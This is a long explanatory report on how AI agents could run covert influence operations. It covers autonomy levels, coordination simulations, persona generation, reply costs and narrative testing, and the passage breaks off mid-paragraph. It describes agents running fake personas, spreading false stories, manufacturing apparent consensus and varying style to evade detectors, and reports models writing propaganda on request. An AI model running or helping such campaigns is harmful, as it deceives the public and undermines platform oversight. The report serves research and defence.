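# False narratives spread by AI agents, and the health of the online information ecosystem

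## What is an influence operation, and what do AI agents add to it?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, armed groups and firms that sell the service all run them. Online, an operator usually controls a set of fake social media accounts that look like they belong to ordinary citizens, and uses them to repeat a narrative, which is a claim or storyline that can be worded in many ways.

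Artificial intelligence already writes much of the content in influence operations. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, finds AI-generated content in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions by themselves, could also take over running the accounts. How much that matters depends on how much of the work agents do and whether the campaigns reach anyone.

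### The basic terms

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines influence operations as efforts to influence public debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. The message doesn't have to be false. In 2016, for example, Russia's military intelligence service stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee, which runs one of the two main American parties. The emails were genuine, but the service pitched them to journalists through an invented activist hacker.

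Falsehood has its own vocabulary, which the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* sets out. Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning any. A man who makes up a story about a deadly vaccine batch to frighten his neighbours is spreading disinformation; a neighbour who believes him and forwards it to her sister is spreading misinformation, even if she copies his words exactly. (The Council's third term, malinformation, covers genuine material that someone shares to do harm, often by making private things public.)

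A persona is the invented identity behind an account, with a name, a history and a manner. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, ran one called "Jenna Abrams", who posed as an opinionated American. Nimmo notes that her tweet about Kim Kardashian got its own short article.

Under its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for sophisticated networks of such accounts in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The policy applies whatever the content, so twenty accounts run by one office, each posing as a different local mother, would break Meta's rules on inauthentic behaviour even if every post were true.

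A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language. If someone asks it for a post about a strike, it writes one. An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and a goal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses the term for an entity that can plan and act towards goals over many rounds. An agent that has access to an account and the goal of getting people to talk about the strike might read what others are writing, publish a reply, look at the reactions and then decide what to do next.

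An AI swarm consists of many agents. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties: the agents keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. For example, three hundred agents would be a swarm if they posed as residents of one city and told each other which arguments were persuading people.

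### Bots, troll farms and writing aids

The earliest automated campaigns used bots, programs that post according to a script. According to *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), one of the first political cases was the 2010 special election in Massachusetts, when a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign on Twitter against one of the candidates. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) describes a case in which only nine fake accounts pushed a single web address.

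Bots were limited by their repetitiveness. A script can post in volume but cannot hold a conversation, and platforms can look for duplicated text and uniform posting rhythms. In 2017 a Polish network posted 15,000 tweets within minutes, accusing protesters of being a fake grassroots movement. The campaign failed to catch on, and by Nimmo's account the traffic was back to zero within a couple of hours.

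Troll farms solved the repetition problem by hiring people. The indictment announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* alleges that the Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of staff, with departments for graphics and finance, and that by July 2016 more than 80 of them were assigned to the American audience. The Week's *The Russian digital agency Mueller indicted ran like 'a propaganda startup'* reports that its budget was about $1.25 million a month. Wages therefore limited the size of an operation, because each additional convincing persona took more staff time.

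Staff's language skills also limited these operations. Staff had to pass as natives of a country they might never have visited, and those who were tired or unskilled copied and pasted text. One Iranian operation in 2020 wrote "U.S. navay" for "U.S. Navy", and researchers could follow the misspelling from site to site.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, predicted that language models would loosen all of these constraints. They expected cheap text to draw in more actors. Fresh wording for each post would remove the copied passages that had exposed many campaigns, and models could help foreign writers sound idiomatic. They called their predictions speculative, but Meta's experience shows they were right that influence operations would adopt language models.

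Writing aids have limits too. A person still has to request the text, choose from it and post it. Language also remains a problem, though it now lies in the models. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes large gaps between performance in English and in African languages, and adds that grammatical text may still fail to persuade anyone in a particular political culture. These weaknesses give speakers of those languages little protection, because the shortage of data that limits the models also weakens automated moderation and fact-checking.

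### Four levels of autonomy

The term "AI-powered campaign" can describe anything from a clerk using a chatbot to a network that runs itself. These campaigns differ in whether a person or the AI decides what happens next.

In a hypothetical case, a bottled-water company wants the residents of a city called Marrow Bay to believe that the new municipal treatment plant is making children ill. The claim is false, and the company wants to hide that it is the source.

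At level 1, AI drafts text for a person. An employee asks a language model to write thirty complaints, each in the voice of a different parent. She throws out the bad ones, edits the rest and posts them by hand from fake accounts. The model doesn't operate the accounts, so the campaign stops when she stops working.

At level 2, a fixed pipeline writes and publishes the posts. Software takes a theme from a list the staff drew up, the model turns it into posts, and the software publishes them on a timetable without anyone reading each one. The steps never change, so if the city releases clean test results at noon, the afternoon's posts won't reflect them unless a person edits the list.

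At level 3, agents run accounts and choose what those accounts do. The agent behind "Dana, mother of two" reads the neighbourhood forum, finds the test results, and questions the laboratory's independence instead of repeating the old claim. Then it replies to a worried father. Each agent decides only for its own account, so the agent behind another persona may keep posting about sick children all week, or contradict Dana, unless an employee steps in.

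At level 4, the agents coordinate as a swarm, sharing what they learn and adapting to it. When doubts about the laboratory draw more replies than talk of illness, the whole network shifts its focus to the laboratory. Some agents raise the subject, others agree with them, and a few stay quiet to keep their credibility for later. The company has set the goal and may check on them once a week.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues propose a similar four-level scale, but number the levels differently. Their second level covers distinct personas that people largely direct. Their third level, which corresponds to level 4 here, covers agents that respond to engagement and coordinate across accounts. Their top level, which they treat as speculative, covers swarms that revise their own intermediate goals.

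They also exclude from their definition of a swarm a flood of AI-written posts, a set of accounts that reposts central messages on a schedule, and a human team that uses AI to manage many profiles. They warn against confusing coordination with autonomy. A thousand accounts that post on one timer, for example, are coordinated but make no decisions. General scales of agent autonomy miss this distinction because they mostly rate one system at a time. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

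Real campaigns will often span more than one level. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect teams of people and models to appear before fully autonomous swarms. People would supply local knowledge, strategic judgement and established accounts, while models would translate and produce content in volume.

### The argument about synthetic consensus

The best-known case for alarm is an article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, published in *Science* in January 2026. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They begin with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They use it to illustrate how cost, pace and limited trial and error constrain any operation that people run by hand.

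They argue that agents could lift those limits by combining five capabilities. One operator could direct thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronise from time to time. Agents could map who talks to whom and enter vulnerable communities with tailored appeals. Varied faces, slang and posting rhythms would get past detectors that look for similarities between accounts. The network could test versions of a message and spread the most effective ones at machine speed. Running continuously, agents could also stay in a community for a long time and slowly shift its conversation.

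The group worries most about synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and that a crowd's judgement is informative only when its members judge independently. Suppose three hundred residents of Marrow Bay separately report brown tap water. Their reports are strong evidence of a problem, but they would be worthless as evidence if one company had written them all. A reader who couldn't tell the difference would still count three hundred witnesses. That mistake would be reasonable, because counting independent witnesses is normally a good way to find things out.

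A single falsehood is easier to counter than an impression that everybody is worried. The city can respond to a falsehood by publishing its test results, and a fact-checker has a definite claim to check. But many of the posts behind the impression may be opinions or questions that nobody could call false. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that a swarm could plant the same narrative in groups that normally disagree, so that the agreement seems to cross party lines. Real people would then repeat it, making some of the consensus real.

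Only part of what the article describes has been observed. Language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies, people have rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans, and deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The thousands of coordinated personas, the rapid message testing and the synthetic consensus are forecasts. The article acknowledges this, describing the routes to harm as conditional and listing trends that might reduce the harm, such as growing scepticism towards unverified content. It also proposes defences that range from platform monitoring to an international observatory.

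Events have since moved closer to the forecast, but it has not come true. In September 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported on crude campaigns in which hundreds of agents opened and ran fake accounts. A month later Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

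The weakest inference is that cheaper and more adaptive campaigns will be more effective. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the 2016 example, linked survey answers from 1,496 American users to the posts in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

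Cheap labour from AI agents might solve the problem of volume, but it does less about an audience that already agrees or competition from the news. On those two problems, the argument depends on agents being much better than trolls at getting into the right communities and earning trust there. They may be, but the 2016 data cannot show it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (October 2026) accepted that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but still treated their influence on public opinion as an open question.

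### The Breakout Scale

Measuring influence directly is hard even with hindsight. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies on the same day in Houston, Texas, over an Islamic centre. Fewer than a dozen people came to protest, an estimated 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo argues that outsiders cannot know whether the operators, working from an office some 5,500 miles away, succeeded without knowing what they wanted.

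The Breakout Scale sorts influence operations into six categories by how their messages visibly spread. Investigators find the insertion point, where the operation first planted its message, and then look for breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry the message to a new audience.

| Category | How far the message has spread | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Iran's Facebook effort around Scotland's 2014 independence referendum |
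| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout on any | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, from a fake website, which Reuters briefly reported |
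| Five | Celebrities or politicians who repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leak of Democratic emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

A category describes an operation at one moment and can later rise or fall. The Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it was back on a single platform with limited breakout. A high category also does not prove that an operation succeeded. The Houston rallies count as Category Six because the organisers had told people to bring their guns, even though turnout was thin.

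The scale works best for campaigns meant to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it fits poorly when wide exposure isn't the goal. The paper quotes the AI company Anthropic, which reached a similar view in 2025 after finding a commercial operation that used its Claude model to run political personas. If the Marrow Bay swarm spent a year befriending forty parents in one private group and changed all their minds, it would still be in Category One, along with spam that nobody read. A single level 1 post that a senator repeated would be in Category Five.

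## How can a group of agents spread a narrative together?

Suppose the bottled-water company runs its Marrow Bay campaign with agents. It has to study the audience, design a narrative, build personas, plant the story, amplify it, answer people who respond, assess the results, and adapt. Troll farms used staff for these jobs. Agents can do much of the work, though they change some jobs far more than others.

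### The stages of a campaign

Employees used to study an audience by reading forums. Agents can now read every public post about the city's water each morning and report who is worried and why. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes campaign tools that watch for new narratives and shifts in public mood. It also cites leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, about a system that collects millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles of political targets. People still decide whose opinion matters. The company may care about every household that buys bottled water, or only about the councillors who vote on the plant's budget.

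An agent can write a storyline in as many versions as the company wants. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3, to write propaganda based on the central claims of news articles. They trained a classifier, which labelled 99 per cent of the GPT-4o and Mistral articles and 77 per cent of the Llama articles as propaganda. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to group pride than human propagandists did, and GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the humans. Llama and Mistral did less name-calling than the humans. Four other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the task. The study measured style, so it doesn't show that the extra emotion would persuade anyone. The company still has to choose its claim, and saying that the plant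 makes children ill is a bigger legal risk than asking who paid for the tests.

Agents can maintain personas more easily than troll-farm staff could. A model can write a biography for "Dana, mother of two" in seconds, and an agent with a stored memory can keep her children's ages consistent for months. People are more useful than agents for local knowledge, such as whether Marrow Bay's parents trust each other more than they trust the city's doctors.

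Planting the story is harder to hand over to agents than amplifying it. An agent can publish the first post, but it can't easily supply a place where people will notice it. The operators in Nimmo's examples used a fake news website or pitched stolen emails to journalists. Scripted bots had already automated most of the amplification. Agents add varied wording and some judgement about which posts to push.

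The biggest change is in replies, which scripted bots handled badly. An agent running a fake persona can answer a worried father at two in the morning and remember days later what he said. Someone still has to decide what to do if a reporter asks to interview the persona.

Agents can also count re-shares, summarise comments and move the campaign towards whatever drew a response. Kunst and colleagues describe an "autopilot" mode in which AI finds divisive issues and drafts the campaign's instructions with little human help. However, re-shares only measure attention, so the company would need a survey or its own sales figures to learn whether residents changed their minds. A manager would also have to say what counts as success.

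### Coordination in a simulated network

An operator who gives each agent its own account also has to get the agents to work together. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much direction that takes, using a simulated network of 50 agents modelled on X. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, which means anyone can download and modify it.

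Ten of the agents were campaigners who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. In each round the agents saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts they followed and half from random others, and could then post, comment, re-share or follow someone. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds.

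The researchers compared three levels of coordination and ran each three times. In the first, the campaigners shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they planned together. Every five rounds, they saw how their posts had performed and each proposed three recommendations. A separate agent then merged these into a ranked list of five strategies for everyone.

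| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaigners' comments that went to each other | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts across the network with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
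| Ordinary users' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Even when the campaigners did not know who their teammates were, 82 per cent of their re-shares were of each other's posts, compared with about 18 per cent if they had chosen accounts at random. They may have recognised each other by the hashtag, which nobody else was using at first. Giving them a list of their teammates' names made the group about as tightly knit as joint planning did, and accounted for roughly three-fifths of the total rise in re-shares by ordinary users.

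Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate almost as well by knowing their allies as by planning with them. If that holds outside the simulation, the gap between level 3 and level 4 is small, and a campaign might have no central planner for investigators to find. But the paper is inconsistent about what the agents were told. According to the main text, they had no coordination guidelines, but according to the appendix, the prompt in the second setting added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the agents were given more than a list of names.

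The campaigners also became more alike, which is the opposite of what Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect from a swarm. Their posts scored around 0.9 for similarity, against about 0.6 for ordinary users. When they planned together, they repeatedly settled on five strategies: boost posts that were already doing well, keep the message consistent, talk to receptive outsiders, promote each other and use the same key phrases. Human-run campaigns have long used these strategies, and repeated phrases have helped to expose them. An operator who wanted the agents to sound different from one another would probably have to instruct them to.

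The results for the audience are weaker. In the first setting, the share of original posts with the hashtag rose from 42 to 54 per cent, but it varied so much between runs that the rise could be chance. The share also includes the campaigners' own posts, and using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it. Coordination brought more re-shares, but the range of users who engaged with each campaigner did not widen. More than 80 per cent of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts, while opponents needed many more.

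These "users" ran on the same language model as the campaigners, so they may respond to its writing in ways that people wouldn't. Campaigners also made up a fifth of the network, a far larger presence than Russian accounts had in the feeds that Eady and colleagues studied. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how agents organise themselves than about how widely they would spread a narrative on a real platform.

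### Small models on ordinary hardware

Each round of that simulation took about an hour on data-centre graphics chips. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) asked whether someone with consumer hardware could produce convincing personas and whether software could check the results without a human editor.

Olejnik used four small models. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome. Olejnik had each model play eight personas, each defined by a few traits such as "far right, aggressive, sarcastic" or "moderate, empathetic, motivational". The personas replied to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it.

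This produced 11,520 replies. One of the same small models then scored them on how well their style, tone and political stance fitted the persona. Average scores ranged from 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the model and the type of reply, and the scorer detected no refusals. Automatic scoring could replace the employee who checks the drafts at level 1, as long as the scores are reliable. Olejnik used no human raters, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the scores.

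The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. On a separate score for political consistency, which runs from 0.9 to 4.6, the sarcastic far-right persona scored 4.5 or 4.6 with every model when answering a counter-argument, while the condescending moderate scored between 3.4 and 3.6. Differences between models explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation in persona fit and political consistency, so an operator who lost access to one model could switch to another without much change in the output. But part of the gap between personas comes from the scoring formula, which gives rhetorical intensity 30 per cent of the weight. A moderate persona therefore scores lower even when the model plays the part well.

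Olejnik also tested how the personas responded to an argument. In half of the trials they replied to the original post, and in the other half to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind. Political consistency was higher when they replied to the comment, at 3.9–4.1 across the models compared with 3.4–3.7. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that the scorer flagged as extreme rose from 42–64 per cent to 69–85 per cent. Arguing with such an account might draw out more extreme material. However, the comment opposed the original post and not necessarily the persona, and each persona replied only once, so the test can't show what happens in a long argument with the same person.

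The paper's abstract states that influence operations can now run end to end on such hardware, but Olejnik tested only writing and scoring, not running accounts, remembering past conversations or deciding when to post. Olejnik thinks adding those functions is a matter of fitting existing parts together, and expects people to keep choosing targets and tactics in the near term. The personas' consistency could also help defenders spot them, since few real people are so consistent.

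### What 10,000 replies cost

At current prices, the writing costs little. Suppose the company runs 1,000 accounts and each writes ten replies a day. For each reply, assume that the model reads 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), covering the persona's description, its memories and the conversation so far, and writes 100 tokens, or about 75 words. The model would then read 20 million tokens and write 1 million a day.

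GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The day's replies would cost 20 × $0.10 + 1 × $0.50 = $2.50. The same replies would cost $50 with the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10 per million tokens, and $200 with the more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

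If a person needed three minutes to read a conversation and answer it, 10,000 replies would take 500 hours. About 63 people could do that work in a day, a team not much smaller than the one the Internet Research Agency assigned to the American audience in 2016. At an assumed wage of $5 an hour, the replies would cost $2,500.

Agents may use far more tokens than this, because they also plan, look things up and discard drafts. The last column shows the cost if they used ten times as many.

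| Who writes the replies | Cost per day | Cost with ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $2.50 | $25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $50 | $500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $200 | $2,000 |
| People at $5 an hour | $2,500 | – |

At the heaviest use, the most expensive model costs nearly as much as low-paid staff. But Olejnik's results suggest that routine replies don't need such a model, and the prices of cheaper models keep falling. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor by roughly 80 per cent in July 2026. The same 10,000 replies would have cost about $26 before the cut and $5.20 after. Covert operators may avoid OpenAI, since it can detect misuse and block them. If they run an open-weight model themselves, they pay for hardware and electricity instead.

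With text this cheap, the company's main expense is likely to be the accounts. If each one cost a dollar to replace and lasted a month, replacing accounts would cost the network $33 a day, thirteen times the cost of Luna's text. A replacement also starts with no friends or history, and an agent can't create a convincing three-year history of ordinary posts in an afternoon.

Attention is even harder to get. *digital yard signs*, a Clemson University report, describes a network of at least 686 accounts that tried to influence the 2024 American election. The accounts produced more than 130,000 posts, about 190 each, and had an average of 23.8 followers. Follower counts understate the reach of replies, because people who have never heard of an account can see its reply under a popular post. But readers have limited time, so if every campaign can buy 10,000 replies for a few dollars, the replies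 will mostly compete with each other.

### Cyborg propaganda

One way around both shortages is to have real people post the messages. Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which a central organiser uses AI to write messages that large numbers of people post under their own names. The organiser sends an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. A model turns it into thousands of different posts, each matched to one participant's background and way of writing. The participants approve and publish them, and software tracks the response so the organiser can adjust the next instruction.

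Companies already sell tools for this. The Catch's *How AI, Disinformation Distorts News and Politics* recounts reporting by Rory White of Canada's National Observer on the Israeli company LogiVote. LogiVote's Victory tool scans for negative posts about a politician and gives supporters an AI-written comment to paste in reply. Kunst and colleagues cite confirmed LogiVote clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They treat other firms' promotional material only as evidence of what those firms say their products can do, and they do not estimate how common such campaigns are.

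The practice makes it harder for platforms and readers to tell organised campaigns from spontaneous support. Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour targets networks built around false identities, but here the identities are real. Supporters have long repeated slogans and signed form letters, and readers could tell from the identical wording that someone had organised them. Readers lose that clue when each supporter's text is personalised.

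Suppose a real father in Marrow Bay distrusts the new plant, and the company's app offers him a comment about it in his own style. He agrees with the comment and posts it, so he hasn't lied about who he is or what he thinks. But his neighbours see forty such comments that week and assume that forty people spoke up independently, when the company prompted all of them. Kunst and colleagues suggest that this hidden direction may be the central moral problem, more than the use of AI to write the words. If so, a note that the company supplied the father's comment would make it much less troubling.

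There are serious arguments for such tools. They could help people who struggle to put their views into words, and let scattered residents compete with a company that can afford advertising. Under an authoritarian government, dissidents could post at the same moment, so that nobody had to go first. Kunst and colleagues accept these arguments only under four conditions: poorer groups can get the tools on similar terms to rich ones, participants can see who is behind an instruction and who pays for it, participants can really change the text, and the organiser is publicly accountable. They conclude that the commercial systems meet none of these conditions. They base this on how firms design and market the tools, which does not show how often participants rewrite the text they receive.

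A campaign is limited mainly by how many people it can recruit. Volunteers cost more to find than fake accounts, and each one could tell a journalist about the campaign. Kunst and colleagues warn that the shortage of volunteers gives organisers a reason to collect data on people who never signed up, by asking participants to report the political leanings of their friends, relatives and neighbours. Organisers can then match those reports to public voter records to find the next recruits.

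## Can agents test which false stories work?

A campaign that can word a story in a hundred ways still has to find out which wording people respond to. Narrative testing means comparing versions of a message on an audience and keeping what works. Advertisers do it openly, and an influence operation can do it with a false story. AI agents can do parts of this work at almost no cost, but they can't supply the audience needed to test the messages.

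### The testing loop

In Marrow Bay, the bottled-water company's agents would write several versions of the story: the plant is making children ill, the mayor's brother won the contract, the city sat on the test results for a month. They would then show each version to a different group of residents, count the clicks and replies, drop the versions that did badly, and write new variations on the best one. After ten rounds of this, the agents might be spreading a story that nobody at the company had thought of.

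The comparison is fair only if the groups are alike. If the story about the mayor goes to a forum for angry taxpayers and the one about children goes to an angling club, the counts reflect the readers as much as the stories. Scientists solve this by randomly assigning people to versions. An ordinary fake account can't do that, because the platform's ranking system determines who sees a post and may show it to many more people after a few early likes.

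Schroeder, Cha and colleagues forecast that swarms may run millions of tiny tests if the agents get "sufficient signals". That condition is hard to meet because the signals are reactions from real people. An operator who can't get enough of them can use a simulated audience of language models prompted to respond as members of a population.

### How many views a live test needs

Suppose 2.0 per cent of the people who see one version of a false story engage with it, and 2.4 per cent engage with another. The second version's engagement rate is a fifth higher, a difference that would matter to a campaign. But chance also affects these rates, so a short test will often pick the wrong version.

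A standard rule of thumb is that each version needs 16 × p(1 − p) / d² views, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from conventionally accepting a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none and requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Here the formula gives 16 × 0.022 × 0.978 / 0.004², or about 21,500 views for each version and 43,000 for the pair.

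| Engagement rates of the two versions | Views needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 2.0% and 2.4% | 21,500 |
| 1.0% and 1.2% | 43,500 |
| 2.0% and 4.0% | 1,160 |
| 0.27% and 1.20% | 1,350 |

Click rates of around 1 per cent are realistic. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) uses an archive of headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. The median click rate in that archive was 1.0 per cent. The last row of the table shows a real pair of headlines from it.

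Small networks don't have this many viewers. If each of the 686 accounts in the Clemson report had posted once and all its followers had seen the post, the posts would have had about 16,300 views in total, too few to test even one version properly. Replies under popular posts can reach more people, but the original post's popularity may then affect the count more than the reply's wording does. A million tests comparing 2.0 with 2.4 would need 43 billion views.

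An operator can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need, though. With only 1,000 views for each version, the better one would come out ahead about 73 per cent of the time, and a wrong choice does the campaign very little harm. A small network can use small tests to drop versions that do badly and find the occasional one that does twice as well as the others, but it can't refine a story through many rounds of small improvements.

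When a platform blocks an ad before anyone sees it, the operators can't learn how well its wording works. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company's systems block most of the ads from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, in this way.

### The ANO Dialog surveys

A campaign can also ask people what they think. The same report describes a network run by ANO Dialog, a state-linked Russian organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019, and a Russian PR firm. The network targeted Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. Meta removed 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, three groups and 14 Instagram accounts. About 8,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages.

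In the United States, the network placed positive articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on news sites that publish for a fee. It also promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him. At the same time, it distributed surveys to measure whether Americans viewed him positively. In Moldova, it attributed its surveys to a research institute that didn't exist.

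Surveys need fewer people than click tests, although an answer is harder to get than a view. By the same rule of thumb, telling an approval rating of 30 per cent from one of 34 per cent takes about 2,200 answers in each survey. The results are hard to interpret, because people who answer a survey they come across online aren't a cross-section of the country, and Dmitriev's ratings could have changed because of ordinary news coverage. To separate the effect of their articles from that of the news, the operators would have needed a comparison group that hadn't seen the articles.

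The surveys were also propaganda. Their questions were often leading and emotionally charged, and the network advertised the results as if they were trustworthy statistics. Answers to such questions are a poor guide to what people thought beforehand. Meta does not report that the operators changed their messages in response to the answers, or that AI agents ran the surveys. The campaign measured opinion while trying to change it, which is only part of the testing loop.

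### IO Factory

A simulation can supply as many viewers as a test needs. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network the team built, in which an influence campaign can run from start to finish. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the *Science* article on swarms. The team intends the system for research and defensive exercises.

The simulation has three kinds of actor. Civilians are ordinary users, each with a persona and a place in the network of followers. Operators run public accounts and receive private campaign instructions. A manager reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators guidance, but never posts. The campaign passes through ten phases, starting with reconnaissance and narrative design. In a late phase called adaptation, the manager can revise its guidance or send the campaign back to an earlier phase, so the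 simulation is a version of the testing loop.

A post has no effect just because an operator has written it. A feed or a search first has to put it in front of a civilian, and the system then records an exposure. Next, a language model acting as a judge rates how relevant and persuasive the post is, which side it takes and how confident the judge is in that reading. Finally, a fixed formula moves the civilian's belief along a scale from 0 to 10. The formula multiplies these factors:

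- the post's persuasiveness, its direction and the judge's confidence
- the civilian's trust in the source and general readiness to change
- a discount for posts the civilian has already seen
- an update rate that the researchers set for each belief

To measure the campaign's effect, the researchers ran each simulation twice. The active run included the operators and the manager. The baseline run had the same civilians, platform and rules, but no campaign. "Directional lift" is the average change in belief in the active run minus that in the baseline run, counted as positive if the difference is in the campaign's intended direction. If trust in Russia rose by 0.5 points in the active run and by 0.3 in the baseline, the lift would be 0.2.

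The main results come from two sets of 13 paired runs, each with 10,000 civilians. The active runs added 1,000 operators. In one set, the operators tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In the other, they tried to lower trust in public institutions.

| Aim of the campaign | Directional lift (scale of 0 to 10) | Exposures that changed a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Raise trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
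| Raise support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three lifts were too consistent across the runs to be due to chance. About half of the civilians had some interaction involving an operator. By the end of the institutions runs, 43 per cent of the civilians' own measured posts were about the campaign's topic, compared with 4 per cent in the other set of runs. The researchers also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but only to show that the software works at that size.

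Lift is a property of the simulator. The formula multiplies every movement by an update rate that the researchers chose, so doubling the rate would roughly double the lift. Real people have no such setting. The statistical tests show that the simulator produces the result reliably, not that people would react the same way. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". They also interpret the two sets separately, so the larger number in the last row doesn't mean that damaging trust in institutions is easier than building trust in Russia.

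The experiment also compared a campaign only with no campaign, not different stories with each other. The Marrow Bay company could use such a system to rank its three stories, but the ranking would be useful only if the simulated residents reacted like the real ones.

### Do simulated audiences respond like real ones?

Language models do best at predicting survey experiments, in which researchers show people different texts and then ask for their opinions. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 such experiments, which measured 469 effects among 119,330 participants in representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers to each version of a text, and the differences between versions were its predicted effects. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects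 and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. They remained accurate for studies published after the model's training data ended.

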